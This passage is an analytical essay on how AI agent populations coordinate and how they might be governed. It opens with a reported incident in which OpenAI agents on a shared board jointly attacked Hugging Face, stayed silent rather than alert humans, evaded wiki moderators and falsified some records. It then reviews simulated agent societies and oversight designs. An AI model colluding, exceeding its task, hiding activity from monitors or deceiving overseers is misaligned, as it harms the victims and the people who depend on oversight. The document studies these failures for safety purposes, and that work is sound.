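One veto clearly worked. An agent with access to an email account considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It was unsure whether this was appropriate, so it asked the board to consent or veto. Another agent objected that this would be *social engineering* (manipulating people into giving access). Although nobody could have forced it to obey, the first agent dropped the idea, reasoning, "Clear VETO, do not email."

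However, the veto changed only how the agents pursued their aim, not the aim itself. The agent that cast it has the same name in METR's account as the one that made the first breakthroughs in the attack, so it apparently objected to deceiving a person even though it was helping to break into a company.

In another case, an agent announced a proposal with higher stakes and said it would go ahead unless somebody vetoed it. It allowed about 40 seconds. Nobody replied, and it went ahead. Agents read quickly, but they have to look at the board first. Suppose that ten agents would have objected, and that each looked at the board once every ten minutes, at unrelated times. The probability that at least one of them would look within a given 40 seconds is

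1 − (1 − 40/600)¹⁰ ≈ 0.5.

A longer notice period would have made the veto more useful, but the agent making the proposal chose the deadline.

Agents on the board also tended to treat a lack of objections as permission. One agent found login details for a cloud service and concluded that, because nobody had placed a hold on them, it was free to see what they gave access to. This rule favours whoever acts first, and it protects outsiders only if an agent thinks to object on their behalf.

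### What the board's rules failed to stop

METR examined 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began. Over 90 per cent of them joined the attack, though some may have done so only briefly. Participation had been about 20 per cent before an agent confirmed that a method of attack worked. Agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical.

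These doubts rarely changed what they did. METR describes one agent that refused to take part at all because it judged the activity malicious. Other agents may have refused too, but some that stayed out may simply have been busy. Another agent obtained access that would have let it shut down or delete Hugging Face's machines. It decided not to do either because of the ethical risk, but continued with the rest of the attack.

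A search of all the transcripts found that between three and six agents, fewer than one in 200, considered alerting humans, and none did. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task, and others that there was no user to tell, but they didn't look for another way to report. Some treated the board as the proper authority. For example, one agent that noticed an exposed secret key asked the board for urgent containment, so its warning went to the group that needed to be stopped.

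The agents on the board were better at correcting some factual errors. When their machines restarted unexpectedly, several blamed a shortage of memory. Others reported restarts when little memory was in use, and the agents abandoned the theory. But the mistaken belief about the scorer survived. Copies of one model may have been prone to the same misreading, but the agents also relied on the same paper, and submitting an answer to test the belief would have ended an agent's run. Under those conditions, independent human experts might have kept the belief too.

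The board had no lasting factions within it, but the whole board was a faction in Madison's sense, because its members shared an aim that conflicted with Hugging Face's rights. Its rules mostly protected members' work from other members.

The attack slowed early on 12 July, when many agents, including every leading coordinator, stopped running at the same moment. METR could not establish why. Hugging Face, the victim, ended the attack the next day by cutting off the remaining agents. OpenAI didn't realise until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Hugging Face had control of its own systems and an obvious reason to defend them, but no agent on the board had a comparable reason to resist the others.

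### Giving up a task for the group

The group needed volunteers for experiments that could crash an agent or ruin its chance of completing its task. The main coordinator appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little of their budget left. Many volunteers thought they had little to lose because they had already seen the answer to their task and believed the scorer would fail them for it.

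One agent agreed to an experiment and then tried to postpone it by two hours. Another pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that the result could save hundreds of other agents. The first agent wrote that its gut was against throwing away its remaining budget, but decided that fairness and the benefit to the group mattered more. METR could not confirm whether it went ahead. In an earlier test, an agent that deliberately risked a crash never returned, and within minutes others warned everybody not to repeat the test.

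The agents gave some weight to their own tasks, so they were not quite second selves in Hume's sense. The agent that invented one of the risky experiments withdrew when its turn came, because it thought the danger to its task outweighed the benefit. But METR noticed no agents trying to benefit from the others' work without contributing. This differs from the public goods experiment, in which models that reasoned at length tended to cooperate less.

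Reporting a cheat requires a willingness to make sacrifices. These agents had that willingness, but they used it to help one another. An overseer can't assume that an agent willing to put a group's interests before its own will also report misconduct.

### Why so many joined

Shared weights are one possible explanation. Agents often understood messages that seemed too short to make sense, and METR suggests this was because the same or similar models were doing similar tasks. They also came up with the same ideas separately. The founder of the main board didn't know that others had started a smaller one five hours earlier, and two agents seem to have invented personal mailboxes independently. But instances of GPT-5.6 Sol also joined the attack, so identical weights weren't necessary. Sol came from the same developer, so this doesn't show whether an unrelated model would have joined.

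The impossible tasks gave many agents a common aim. METR used AI to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several motives for each. The AI classified 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and 21 as wanting to help their peers or strengthen the group. Agents that still hoped to cheat also had a reason not to alert anyone. Agents that saw their own task as hopeless no longer had this reason, but they stayed silent too.

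Training may account for some of the cooperation. OpenAI says it trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and that some of this training happened while the earlier message board was in use. OpenAI says separately that it meant most agents to work alone, but that some training tasks let them delegate work and talk to one another. If agents that used the unauthorised board completed more tasks, training would have reinforced using it. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not allow it to investigate this.

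Agents may also have followed one another's example. One acknowledged that the attack was outside its assignment, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The jump in participation from about 20 to over 90 per cent looks like imitation, but each agent could also have decided separately that the attack had become worthwhile once somebody proved it could work.

To separate these explanations, researchers could run the same model on tasks that all have solutions, hide what other agents are doing, or replace half of the agents with another developer's model. METR couldn't run these experiments with the research model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. On present evidence, the impossible tasks best explain the agents' motive, while shared weights and training more plausibly explain their silence. Neither of Madison's remedies for faction held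 here, because the test gave the agents a common motive and the shared server let them act together.

### How much the silence proves

If 1,200 agents each decided independently whether to report an attack like this one, silence from all of them would make us fairly confident that fewer than one in 400 would report it. At any reporting rate above about one in 400, all 1,200 would stay silent less than 5 per cent of the time.

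However, we have reason to doubt that the agents were independent. If a single shared disposition decided for all 1,200, their silence would count as one observation, and by the same standard it would rule out only reporting rates above 95 per cent. If they behaved like ten independent groups, it would rule out rates above about 26 per cent. A few agents did consider telling someone, so their reasoning was not identical. But the earlier leak calculation predicts this outcome for a model whose training left it with almost no inclination to report.

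These agents had no obvious person to contact, and some of them gave this as a reason for not reporting. Agents with a clearly marked reporting channel might behave differently.

The figure of over 90 per cent needs similar caution. METR studied transcripts of agents that had found the board, most of which had an impossible task and had gone looking for a way to cheat. Tens of thousands of others were running, and OpenAI did not let METR publish the exact number. So nobody can say what proportion of the model's instances would have joined if all of them had seen the board.

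The transcripts were also too long for three people to read, so METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read them. Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, its summary didn't make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. METR didn't catch Sol lying, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified, though the ones METR found were only small and obvious tests. These problems make the counts less certain, especially those for rare behaviour such as refusing to join or thinking of alerting a human.

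### The wiki that agents borrowed

Other OpenAI agents had organised in public a few weeks earlier. Reuters reported that independent researchers had found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. The agents used the site as a message board, and Fortune (2026) reported that they shared advice on cheating, hacking and hiding their behaviour from human monitors. OpenAI told Reuters that this activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face attack.

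According to a timeline by the programmer Simon Willison, agents began posting lists of links on 24 May, and a human moderator cleaned up the pages on 2 June. Activity surged on 16 June, with about 13,000 edits over the following week. On 19 June, agents noticed that a moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, and they began making backup copies with names that started with ZZZ. The edits stopped on 22 June, presumably because OpenAI intervened, but resumed briefly at the start of July.

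These agents were apparently looking up facts on the web under a time limit, so agents can start organising even outside a hacking test. The human check on the wiki was also too weak. The moderator could delete pages but couldn't stop the agents that wrote them, and the agents treated the deletions as a technical problem to work around.

Volunteers have since searched for similar activity elsewhere. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), by 10 September they had found likely agent posts on at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high-school chemistry class. Most of these finds are a handful of posts, and many have not been independently confirmed. At that point, OpenAI had acknowledged only the activity on the German wiki. On most of the newly found sites, the volunteers can read what the agents wrote but can't tell who was running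 them. Agent identifiers are meant to provide that information.

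## What happens when simulated societies of agents are given human institutions?

The agents on OpenAI's message board made up their own rules, and none of the rules METR describes let members dismiss a coordinator. Other researchers have built small societies of agents and given them human institutions, including elections, constitutions, taxes and common property. These researchers can rerun the same society with one rule changed, which is impossible with a real parliament.

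### A parliament with scripted grudges

*Democracy-in-Silico* (Srinivasan and Patapati, 2025) simulated a state with 17 agents: ten citizens, four legislators from different parties, a prime minister, a media outlet and a mediator. DeepSeek-R1 played the citizens, politicians and media, and GPT-4o played the mediator. Each character had a backstory with a trauma, a hidden agenda and subjects that made it lose its temper. Over ten legislative sessions, the state faced a 40 per cent budget shortfall and later a water shortage, with rumours that a council member was diverting water to political allies.

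The researchers could vary three institutions. Elections used either first-past-the-post or proportional representation. The constitution was either a minimal charter or a detailed one that added principles such as minority participation and public welfare to the politicians' prompts. Debate was either free or led by a mediator that proposed compromises.

To measure misuse of power, a program searched speeches, bills and media reports for language about acts such as suppressing the opposition or bypassing the legislature. It weighted each match by severity to produce a Power-Preservation Index. The index averaged 1.85 with the minimal charter and free debate, 0.92 with the detailed charter and free debate, and 0.45 with the detailed charter and the mediator. Across these three setups, the number of policies enacted rose from two to six to nine.

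All three of these conditions used first-past-the-post, so the results don't show whether the voting system mattered. They also don't show what the mediator would have achieved without the detailed charter. The mediator ran on a different model from the politicians, so it added a second set of weights as well as a new procedure.

The charter worked more like an instruction than a democratic check. Politicians who had read that they should include the minority talked less about excluding it, without anyone having to stop them. A politician who abused power without saying so would also have scored well. The experiment gives some evidence that principles and mediation change how agents argue under pressure, but no evidence that voters can restrain or remove a bad leader.

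### Voting on taxes

An earlier experiment let agents change their tax law by voting. *Project Sid* (2024), a technical report by the company Altera, describes a society in the video game Minecraft with 25 voters who paid tax, three influencers who campaigned for or against taxation, and one agent that managed the vote. The law required voters to put about 20 per cent of their possessions in a community chest every two minutes. Halfway through each 20-minute run, the manager updated the law with amendments that the voters had approved.

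In Altera's simulation, agent voters paid about 20 per cent in tax before the tax law changed. In one run with anti-tax influencers, they cut the rate to between 5 and 10 per cent and then paid 9 per cent. Pro-tax influencers pushed payments up. When Altera kept the law fixed whatever the voters wanted, payments stayed the same, so campaigning alone did not explain the changes in payments.

The voters followed a law they had helped write, and the report mentions no penalty for evasion. But three agents without a vote could sway an electorate of 25 in either direction. The voters chose only a tax rate and had no leader to remove. Altera acknowledged that agents trained on existing human knowledge can't show how a society would invent democracy from nothing.

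### Sharing a lake

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, tested whether agents could protect a common resource with no formal institutions. In their simulation, GovSim, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what everyone took, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit. If each agent takes 10 tons a month, each ends the year with 120 tons. If each takes 20, they empty the lake in the first month. Two other versions replace the lake, one with a pasture and the other with a river. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) explains that all five agents are instances of the same model.

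Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models, most of which destroyed their shared resource before the year ended in every run. The best, GPT-4o, preserved it in 53.3 per cent of runs. Letting the agents talk to each other reduced overuse by 21 per cent. Agents also did better when the prompt described what would happen if everyone took too much.

The researchers then added a newcomer, instructed to maximise its own profit, to a group of four GPT-4o agents. The survival rate fell from eight runs in 15 to five (33.3 per cent), a difference that could easily be chance. In one run, the original members persuaded the newcomer to take less, but a group that can only persuade depends on the newcomer agreeing.

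Later experiments added institutions to the lake simulation. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) let agents elect a leader, who guided the discussion but could not set anyone's catch. In one set of runs, the resource never survived when the leader was always a competitive character, but it survived in 90 per cent of runs when agents elected leaders from a pool that leaned towards competitive characters. This suggests that elections can reduce the harm from bad candidates, but in another set of runs the resource survived under elected leaders only 40 per cent of the time. The researchers assigned the candidates' characters, so the test doesn't show whether voters would notice a candidate's hidden aim.

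In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), five agents wrote laws as short computer programs. If a majority approved a law, the simulation automatically ran it every round. Laws could limit catches, redistribute savings or remove a member. Rehm tested eight models from four providers, with 40 runs in each main condition.

When fish were plentiful, the group completed all 12 rounds without anyone starving in 75.0 per cent of runs with law-making and 52.5 per cent without. The difference was not statistically significant after Rehm corrected for multiple comparisons. When the lake could not feed all five agents, the figures were 2.5 per cent with law-making and zero without.

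Agents often proposed removing members so the others could eat, but the group passed only 1.6 per cent of the bills whose preview named a victim. Letting one agent enact laws alone raised the success rate under severe scarcity to 15 per cent, which was again not a significant change. A starting treasury of 100 units raised the rate to 27.5 per cent, mostly because the agents shared out the savings and kept every member.

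Rehm also put different versions of one removal law to a vote. Voters approved it 8.3 per cent of the time when the preview showed who would be removed immediately, and 54.7 per cent when the removal would happen in a later round and the preview showed no victim. Two-thirds or more of voters mentioned the removal in their reasons for voting on the delayed version, so most understood it. A faction could exploit this by writing harmful laws that take effect later. Naming the future victim on the ballot would help, but this raised opposition mainly when the victim was the voter.

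Voters did respond to due-process rules. When the prompt said that removal required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning, approval of removing another agent fell by 28 percentage points. The bill met none of these requirements, so voters who changed their minds were applying the rule correctly. However, the agents were deciding whom to sacrifice during a famine, and the results might be different for a vote to remove a member who has abused power.

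### How few agents can overturn a convention

Societies adopt many rules without voting on them. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied how such rules arise in groups of usually 24 agents, all running on the same model. In each round, two randomly paired agents each chose a letter from a list. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its last five interactions and didn't know that it belonged to a larger group.

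All four models tested still settled on a single letter, as did groups of up to 200 agents. Some letters won much more often than others, even when individual agents showed no preference in their first choice. The bias developed as agents reacted to successes and failures, so a developer who tested one agent alone would have missed it.

Ashery and colleagues then added a committed minority, agents that always chose a different letter. In one case, a single committed agent in a group of 48, or 2 per cent, was enough to convert everyone else. With another model, the group switched only when 67 per cent of its members were committed agents. The threshold depended on the model and on which letter the group already used. Groups running on Llama 3.1 abandoned their weaker convention without outside pressure. Experiments with people have supported a threshold of about 25 per cent.

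A company that relies on its agents' habit of reporting fraud therefore can't assume that one rogue instance will be harmless. It also can't infer from these results that the habit would collapse, because the agents in the experiment lost nothing of value by switching letters. A more informative test would use a rule that agents lose something by following, such as a rule to report a partner.

### Fifteen days with mixed models

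Few of these experiments run for long or mix models, but *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) did both. It ran five worlds of ten agents each for 15 days and gave the agents roles such as engineer, scientist and mediator. The agents could visit about 40 places, use more than 120 tools and vote at a town hall on proposals to change the world's rules or resources, which passed with 70 per cent approval. The rules banned theft, violence and arson, but the tools made all three possible. Agents died if they ran out of energy or if the others voted to remove them.

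| World | Alive after 15 days | Voting |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Moderate turnout, 55–85% in favour |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | A few proposals, high approval |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | No votes |
| Mixed | 3 | Highest turnout, close to 55% in favour |

Some populations died out despite having elections. The Grok agents were all dead within four days, after widespread violence and arson, and the GPT-5-mini agents wrote proposals but never voted on them. Grok agents made about 25 vote-buying offers, but the researchers could confirm only two completed deals across all five worlds. In one of those, the recipient publicly repudiated the payment and returned it.

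The Claude world had no recorded theft, violence or arson, but it had the most confirmed lies, including 18 cases of an agent saying it had run out of credits when it still had some. So a society with little visible crime may still need auditors.

The mixed world had three Gemini agents, three Grok agents, two Claude agents and two GPT-5-mini agents. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6 per cent of their actions in their own world and 0.4 per cent in the mixed world. The rate for Gemini agents fell from 5.3 to 4.2 per cent. Claude agents went from no violations to three in 8,168 actions, and the rate for GPT-5-mini agents barely changed.

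Akkil and colleagues conclude that an agent's behaviour depends partly on the agents around it. The change in Grok is large enough to take seriously, but the explanation is uncertain. They attribute it to a majority that mostly kept the rules, but elsewhere they describe the majority in the same world as high-violation. The Grok world also collapsed so early that its agents faced very different conditions. These figures come from one representative run of each world, although the researchers ran each several times and saw similar overall outcomes.

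Agents running on the same weights also behaved differently. Two of the three Gemini agents in the mixed world committed 216 of its 237 violations, while the third committed three. The difference must have come from their roles, memories or encounters, or perhaps from luck. Knowing only how many agents ran on each model would not have been enough to predict which ones were dangerous.

Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, separated the effects of model and character more carefully. They built simulated social networks of 20 to 40 agents from five models and had different models play the same character in different runs. In networks with four models, the model explained 31.7 per cent of the variation in comments per post and the character explained 5.6 per cent. In networks with two models, the figures were 10.2 and 8.6 per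 cent.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b received more comments than any other model in 94 per cent of the runs that included it. Its agents favoured one another's posts, but agents running Mistral's Magistral-Small tended to avoid posts by their own model, so agents that share weights don't always favour one another. The simulated networks had no elections or offices, and popularity is a weak proxy for political power, so the study mainly shows that the choice of model matters.

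### Agreement from one source, opposition from a script

If ten copies of a model approve almost every proposal, the proposals may be good, or the copies may share the same tastes. We can't tell which from a world with only one model, so the 98 per cent approval in the Claude world is weak evidence that its institutions produced consensus. Shared weights don't guarantee agreement, though, because the Gemini agents also shared weights and regularly voted against proposals.

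Giving copies different characters only partly solves the problem. In Roytburg and Ippolito's networks, a program could identify an agent's model from its choice of words 92 per cent of the time, but its character only 33 per cent of the time.

Opposition can also come from the prompt. One legislator in *Democracy-in-Silico* threatened to cut projects in her colleagues' districts, but her prompt had given her a ruined father and a history of resentment. The tax influencers, the greedy fisherman and the committed minorities were also instructed to act as they did. These experiments can test how a group responds to an opponent, but not how often one would appear without prompting. The crimes in *Emergence World* are better evidence of the models' own tendencies because the rules prohibited them, though giving the agents a tool for arson may have suggested using it.

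Some results hold up much better than others when researchers change the model or the prompt.

| Result | With other models | With other prompts or conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Agents settle on a shared convention | All four models | Also with other letters and wordings |
| A small minority overturns a convention | Threshold from 2% to 67% | Threshold depends on the convention |
| Voters resist a removal more when they see the victim | Seven of eight models | Also when voters read the law's full code |
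| Due process makes voters less willing to remove another agent | All eight models | Only one wording tested |
| Agents accept their own removal in a famine | Varies by model | From 2.5% to 91%, depending on one added note |
| Law-making helps when fish are plentiful | Improvement in five of eight models | Almost no benefit under scarcity |
| A charter and mediator reduce talk of seizing power | One model played the politicians | No comparison of different personas |

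The note about agents' duty to the community produced 91 per cent approval, and the one with instructions to pursue their own interests produced 2.5 per cent. Anyone who can edit the agents' instructions could therefore change the outcome of a vote without changing the voters, the law or the count. Results about how ballots affect voters look more dependable than claims that agents are naturally selfish or public-spirited.

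### An experiment on shared weights

None of these studies isolates the effect of shared weights on a democratic check. *Emergence World* compares uniform and mixed populations but also changes which models are present. Roytburg and Ippolito rotate the models but give the agents nothing to govern.

A better experiment could use the payments committee again. Nine agents would supervise a treasurer, whom they could dismiss by majority vote. The researchers would choose nine models and vary only the number of seats that run on the same weights: one, three, five, seven or all nine. Different models would fill the remaining seats. Each model would take a turn as the copied model and move between seats, so that on average every model appeared equally often at each level of sharing. Otherwise, a result might only reflect that the copied model was unusually good or bad at the job.

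All committee members would get the same instructions, documents, time and voting rule, and would run on the same servers without exchanging memories. Nobody would tell them which models the others used. The treasurer would follow a script, stealing in half the cases and behaving honestly in the rest. The researchers would record both how often the committee dismissed thieves and how often it kept honest treasurers, since counting only dismissals would reward a committee that dismissed everybody.

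Suppose, for example, that six of the nine models always vote to dismiss a thief and three never do. A committee with one agent on each model always dismisses the thief, by six votes to three. A committee of nine copies of one model, chosen at random, dismisses the thief 67 per cent of the time. Five copies give the same result, because they already form a majority. With three copies, and the other six seats filled by different models chosen at random, the committee dismisses the thief about 82 per cent of the time.

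Sharing weights could also help. If only four of the nine models would dismiss a thief, the fully mixed committee never does, while a committee of nine copies of one model, picked at random, does so 44 per cent of the time. Under these assumptions, copying lets one model's judgement decide the whole vote, so whether it is harmful depends on the model. The differences would probably be smaller in practice, because models from different developers make many of the same mistakes.

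Copies might also be lenient towards a treasurer that is a copy of themselves. To test this, the researchers could keep the thefts and evidence the same but let the treasurer write its own defence, using the same model as the copies in half the runs and another model in the rest. If the copies were lenient only towards a treasurer running their own model, the cause would be favouritism or a shared way of arguing rather than a general reluctance to dismiss. A separate program could rewrite every defence in the same style, which would help to show whether members were recognising the treasurer's writing. The researchers could then repeat the test after telling members which model the treasurer used.

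Repeating every case a thousand times would give precise results for these nine models but reveal little about other models. Researchers with a limited budget should therefore add models before they add repetitions.

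## Which institutions would populations of agents need instead?

In that experiment, the committee can dismiss its treasurer because the researchers choose the members, count the votes and enforce the result. Agents that belong to many companies and meet on the internet would have nobody to do this. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) is the most detailed proposal for solving this problem. In its design, agents write rules, software carries them out and humans settle disputes.

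Ruan and Zhang worry that a group of agents with different owners can plan, carry out and judge its own work without any owner seeing the whole process. They want agents to put their rules into *smart contracts*, programs that enforce an agreement automatically. These would run on a public blockchain, where a programmer could read the rule an agent voted for, even though nobody can reliably read the agent's reasoning.

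### One rule's passage through AgentCity

Suppose 100 agents share a budget for checking a supplier's 10,000 invoices. Each agent has an owner on a public register and has paid a deposit. One agent proposes having two agents check each invoice, and finds the five sponsors that a proposal needs. An official agent called the Regulator circulates data on past performance. The agents then hold a straw poll and discuss the proposal for up to three rounds, speaking in random order.

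Other agents propose checking each invoice once or checking only a sample. At least 60 of the 100 agents must vote, and each ranks all the proposals. Suppose exactly 60 do:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | One check | Two checks | Sample |
| 20 | Sample | Two checks | One check |
| 15 | Two checks | Sample | One check |

AgentCity uses Copeland's method, which compares the proposals in pairs. The two-check proposal beats the one-check proposal 35 to 25 and the sample proposal 40 to 20, so it wins. If only first choices counted, the one-check proposal would win with 25 votes.

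Software then compares the winning rule with a constitution that humans wrote and agents cannot change. It checks that the rule stays within budget, agents with the necessary skills exist, no branch takes over another's job, and the tasks fit together. Another official agent, the Codifier, enters the rule's budget, deadline and quality standard into a contract template, and a program checks that they match what the voters approved. Ruan and Zhang say this makes unconstitutional laws impossible, but a rule could pass all four tests and still cheat the supplier.

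Agents now bid for the work. By default, each bid gets a score of

0.6 × reputation × skill match + 0.4 × (1 − price/budget).

For a task with a budget of $100, a perfectly qualified agent with a reputation of 0.9 that asks for $80 scores 0.62. New agents start with a reputation of 0.5, so an equally qualified newcomer would have to charge less than $20 to win. The formula rewards reliable work but also favours agents that arrived early. An agent whose reputation has fallen to 0.3 would gain by returning under a new name, so the register has to identify owners reliably.

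The winner does the work and submits a cryptographic summary of its records so it can't rewrite them later. Software looks for unusual behaviour, and other agents repeat the work on valuable tasks. If something looks wrong, the software freezes the task and a panel of at least five humans reviews the evidence. The panel can lift the freeze, order a penalty or amend the constitution. The agent's owner pays any penalty out of the deposit.

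AgentCity therefore replaces the missing body with a registered owner who has money to lose. But it still gives every agent one vote, so an owner can get 21 more votes by paying 21 more deposits. The deposits are refundable, so they cost little if the owner breaks no rule. Borrowing the $21,000 for a week at 5 per cent a year costs about $20, which would be a cheap way to win a vote on a large contract.

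The human judges also pay deposits, which for a panel of seven would add up to the value of the project. Ruan and Zhang calculate that bribing five members would cost at least 71 per cent of that value. They call such bribery irrational, but a thief who paid $500,000 in bribes and could steal all of a $700,000 project would still make $200,000. Under the default settings, the institution's treasury would receive $51,000 a month and pay out $98,700, so humans would have to adjust the fees or payments.

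As of the April 2026 version of their paper, Ruan and Zhang had run only small pilot studies with mock contracts, which showed that the experiment was feasible. The main experiment, then in progress, puts 200 agents through 200 rounds under four arrangements: no rules, rules in prompts, enforced contracts, and the full system with money and adjudication. Halfway through, 15 hostile agents join, 20 reputable ones leave, and a finished piece of work fails its audit. Ruan and Zhang predicted that agents under the full system would complete more than 80 per cent of the project's milestones, and agents without rules fewer than 40 per cent. A program with fixed decision rules replaces the human panel, so the experiment can't show whether human judges would be fast or fair enough.

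### If every legislator runs on one model

Suppose all 100 agents checking invoices run on the same model, and the model overestimates its own accuracy. The agents may sponsor the proposal for a single check, find it convincing in discussion and vote for it. Their owners' instructions would make them differ somewhat, but the 100 votes could still reflect little more than one opinion.

A shared model also makes conspiracies harder for AgentCity to detect. The system looks for agents that rank proposals similarly, as members of a voting bloc tend to do. With five proposals there are 120 possible rankings, so if 200 agents ranked at random, about three groups of five or more would match exactly. With 20 proposals, chance matches almost disappear, but copies of a model may still agree because they judge the proposals alike. The detector would then flag much of the electorate unless it were made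 less sensitive, in which case it could miss a real conspiracy.

Repeating the work fails for a similar reason. As Ruan and Zhang acknowledge, agents that share a model can make the same mistake and confirm each other's results. Someone who tampered with the model's training could also make every copy respond to a hidden phrase. A proposal containing the phrase could get sponsors, win the vote and pass inspection by other agents. The software's budget limit would still work, and so would the human panel if somebody alerted it.

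Ruan and Zhang say that their system has no defence left if the human panel fails and most agents turn hostile. If all the agents run on one model, most of them can turn hostile at once. Ruan and Zhang recommend using models from several providers. However, the planned experiment uses one main model and a second only for a subset, so it is unlikely to show how much mixing models would help.

*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026), a working paper that has not been peer-reviewed, describes a larger system with the same three branches. Its agents work inside *trusted execution environments*, sealed parts of a processor that can prove which program they are running. Disputes go to a "Judicial DAO", a court run as a decentralised autonomous organisation.

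AgentCity's public contracts show which programs work together but not what happens inside each one. The sealed processor would help with this problem, but it can't show that the program's judgement is sound. A few investors could also gain control of the court if it gives votes to holders of the project's digital currency, as many such organisations do. Ruan accepts that the theory doesn't yet explain when participants should regard the organisation's decisions as legitimate. The paper illustrates the design with a case study of international payments but doesn't test it there.

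### Rules with penalties

There is better evidence that enforcement can change what agents do. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) simulated two firms, each run by a language model, that sold the same two products. Every round, the firms chose how much of each product to make, and prices fell as total output rose. The firms could not talk to each other but could see past prices and quantities.

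The market came from an earlier study, in which a product's price was 100 − *Q*/2, where *Q* was its total output. When the firms' costs differed, each could make one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50. If they compete, each firm makes about 46.7 units of its cheaper product and 26.7 of the other, the price is 63.3, and each earns about 1,444 a round. If they divide the market so that each makes only its cheaper product, the most profitable output is 60 units each, the price rises to 70, and each earns 1,800 a round, about 356 more than when they compete.

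The condition for deterring fraud by an A-corp also applies to collusion between firms. If the authorities detect the collusion half the time, the penalty has to cost each firm about 711 for every round in which it colluded.

The experiment compared three arrangements. The first had no rules, and the second put a ban on collusion in the firms' prompts. In the third, a program called the Oracle searched public market data for signs that the firms had divided the market. Another program, the Controller, could respond with a warning, then a fine, then a suspension. It could impose only the penalties in a published rulebook, and it recorded each one in a permanent log. Firms could regain good standing by competing again.

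Severe collusion occurred in 50 per cent of the 90 runs without rules and 5.6 per cent of the 90 runs with enforcement. Average severity fell from 3.1 to 1.8 on a scale from 0 to 4. A written ban did not reliably reduce collusion, so a company that only tells its agents not to collude may not be doing enough.

Penalties of this kind give agents a common need, since every firm has to stay in the market to make money. They worked here on agents whose goal was profit, but might not work on an agent with no use for money. The Oracle also searched for much the same pattern that the main results measured, so firms might have learned to avoid the pattern without lowering their prices. Half of the pairings used the same model for both firms, but the overall figures combine these with the mixed pairings, so they don't show whether shared weights made enforcement harder.

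The firms had no vote on the rules and no power over the Controller, so this was closer to policing than to democracy. Letting agents write the rules might help. Ruan and Zhang cite Elinor Ostrom's experiments with people who shared a resource. Groups achieved 37 per cent of the possible benefit without communication, and 97 to 100 per cent when they could talk repeatedly and impose their own penalties. People also complied more with rules they had made themselves than with identical rules imposed from outside. In a 2025 replication with language models, agreements backed by penalties produced the full benefit, but communication alone failed. For agents, the evidence currently supports penalties more strongly than self-government.

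### Markets with gates

A larger population would need penalties and also limits on whom agents can deal with. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) distinguishes agent economies that somebody designs from those that arise spontaneously, and sealed economies from those that trade freely with the outside world. It describes a spontaneous and open economy as the default.

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a designed economy with a few controlled connections to the outside. They worry that many limited agents could together match a human across all kinds of work, even if none could alone. To enter the market, an agent would need to meet safety standards and have a cryptographic identity traceable to a legal owner. It would also have to pay a deposit for dangerous tasks.

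The market would consist of smaller markets with barriers between them. An agent that runs code, for example, could contact one that retrieves customer data only through a slow, monitored gateway. Programs called *circuit breakers* would slow or stop abnormal activity, such as a surge in messages or an agent creating new agents too quickly.

A circuit breaker might have stopped OpenAI's agents within hours of the first note on their message board. OpenAI's staff had found an earlier board and let the test continue. A circuit breaker would stop the agents first and require somebody to justify restarting them.

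Tomašev and colleagues also suggest a tiny tax on each interaction. A one-cent tax on each of the roughly 70,000 messages and files on the OpenAI agents' board would have totaled about $700, or less than 60 cents per agent. That would do little to discourage an attack, but a tax could deter a company from flooding a market with millions of automated offers.

Whether agents should know the rules is harder to settle. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues publish their whole rulebook, but Tomašev and colleagues would hide exactly what triggers an intervention, because capable agents could otherwise stay just below the limit. Secret limits, however, make it hard for owners to contest a penalty or the public to notice favouritism. A reasonable compromise would be to publish what agents must not do and how large the penalties are, but keep secret when inspections happen and which signals inspectors use.

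The proposal relies on several layers of protection that fail for different reasons. If four layers each miss 10 per cent of attacks independently, one attack in 10,000 gets through all four. But if the same model certifies agents, monitors the market and judges disputes, an attack that gets past it in one job may get past it in all of them. The share of attacks that get through could then be much closer to one in ten.

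Tomašev and colleagues report no tests, and they acknowledge major drawbacks. Safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive, so customers may choose one that skips them unless certified agents can charge more. Each connection to the outside world makes the market more useful but easier to escape from. Someone who gained control of the central register could disable the protections or use them against competitors.

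### Offices with different employers

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, have more faith in institutional roles than in markets. They compare today's training methods, in which people correct a model's answers, to a parent correcting a child, and doubt that such methods can work for billions of agents. Societies instead rely on institutions such as courts, where the roles of judge, attorney and jury stay the same no matter who fills them.

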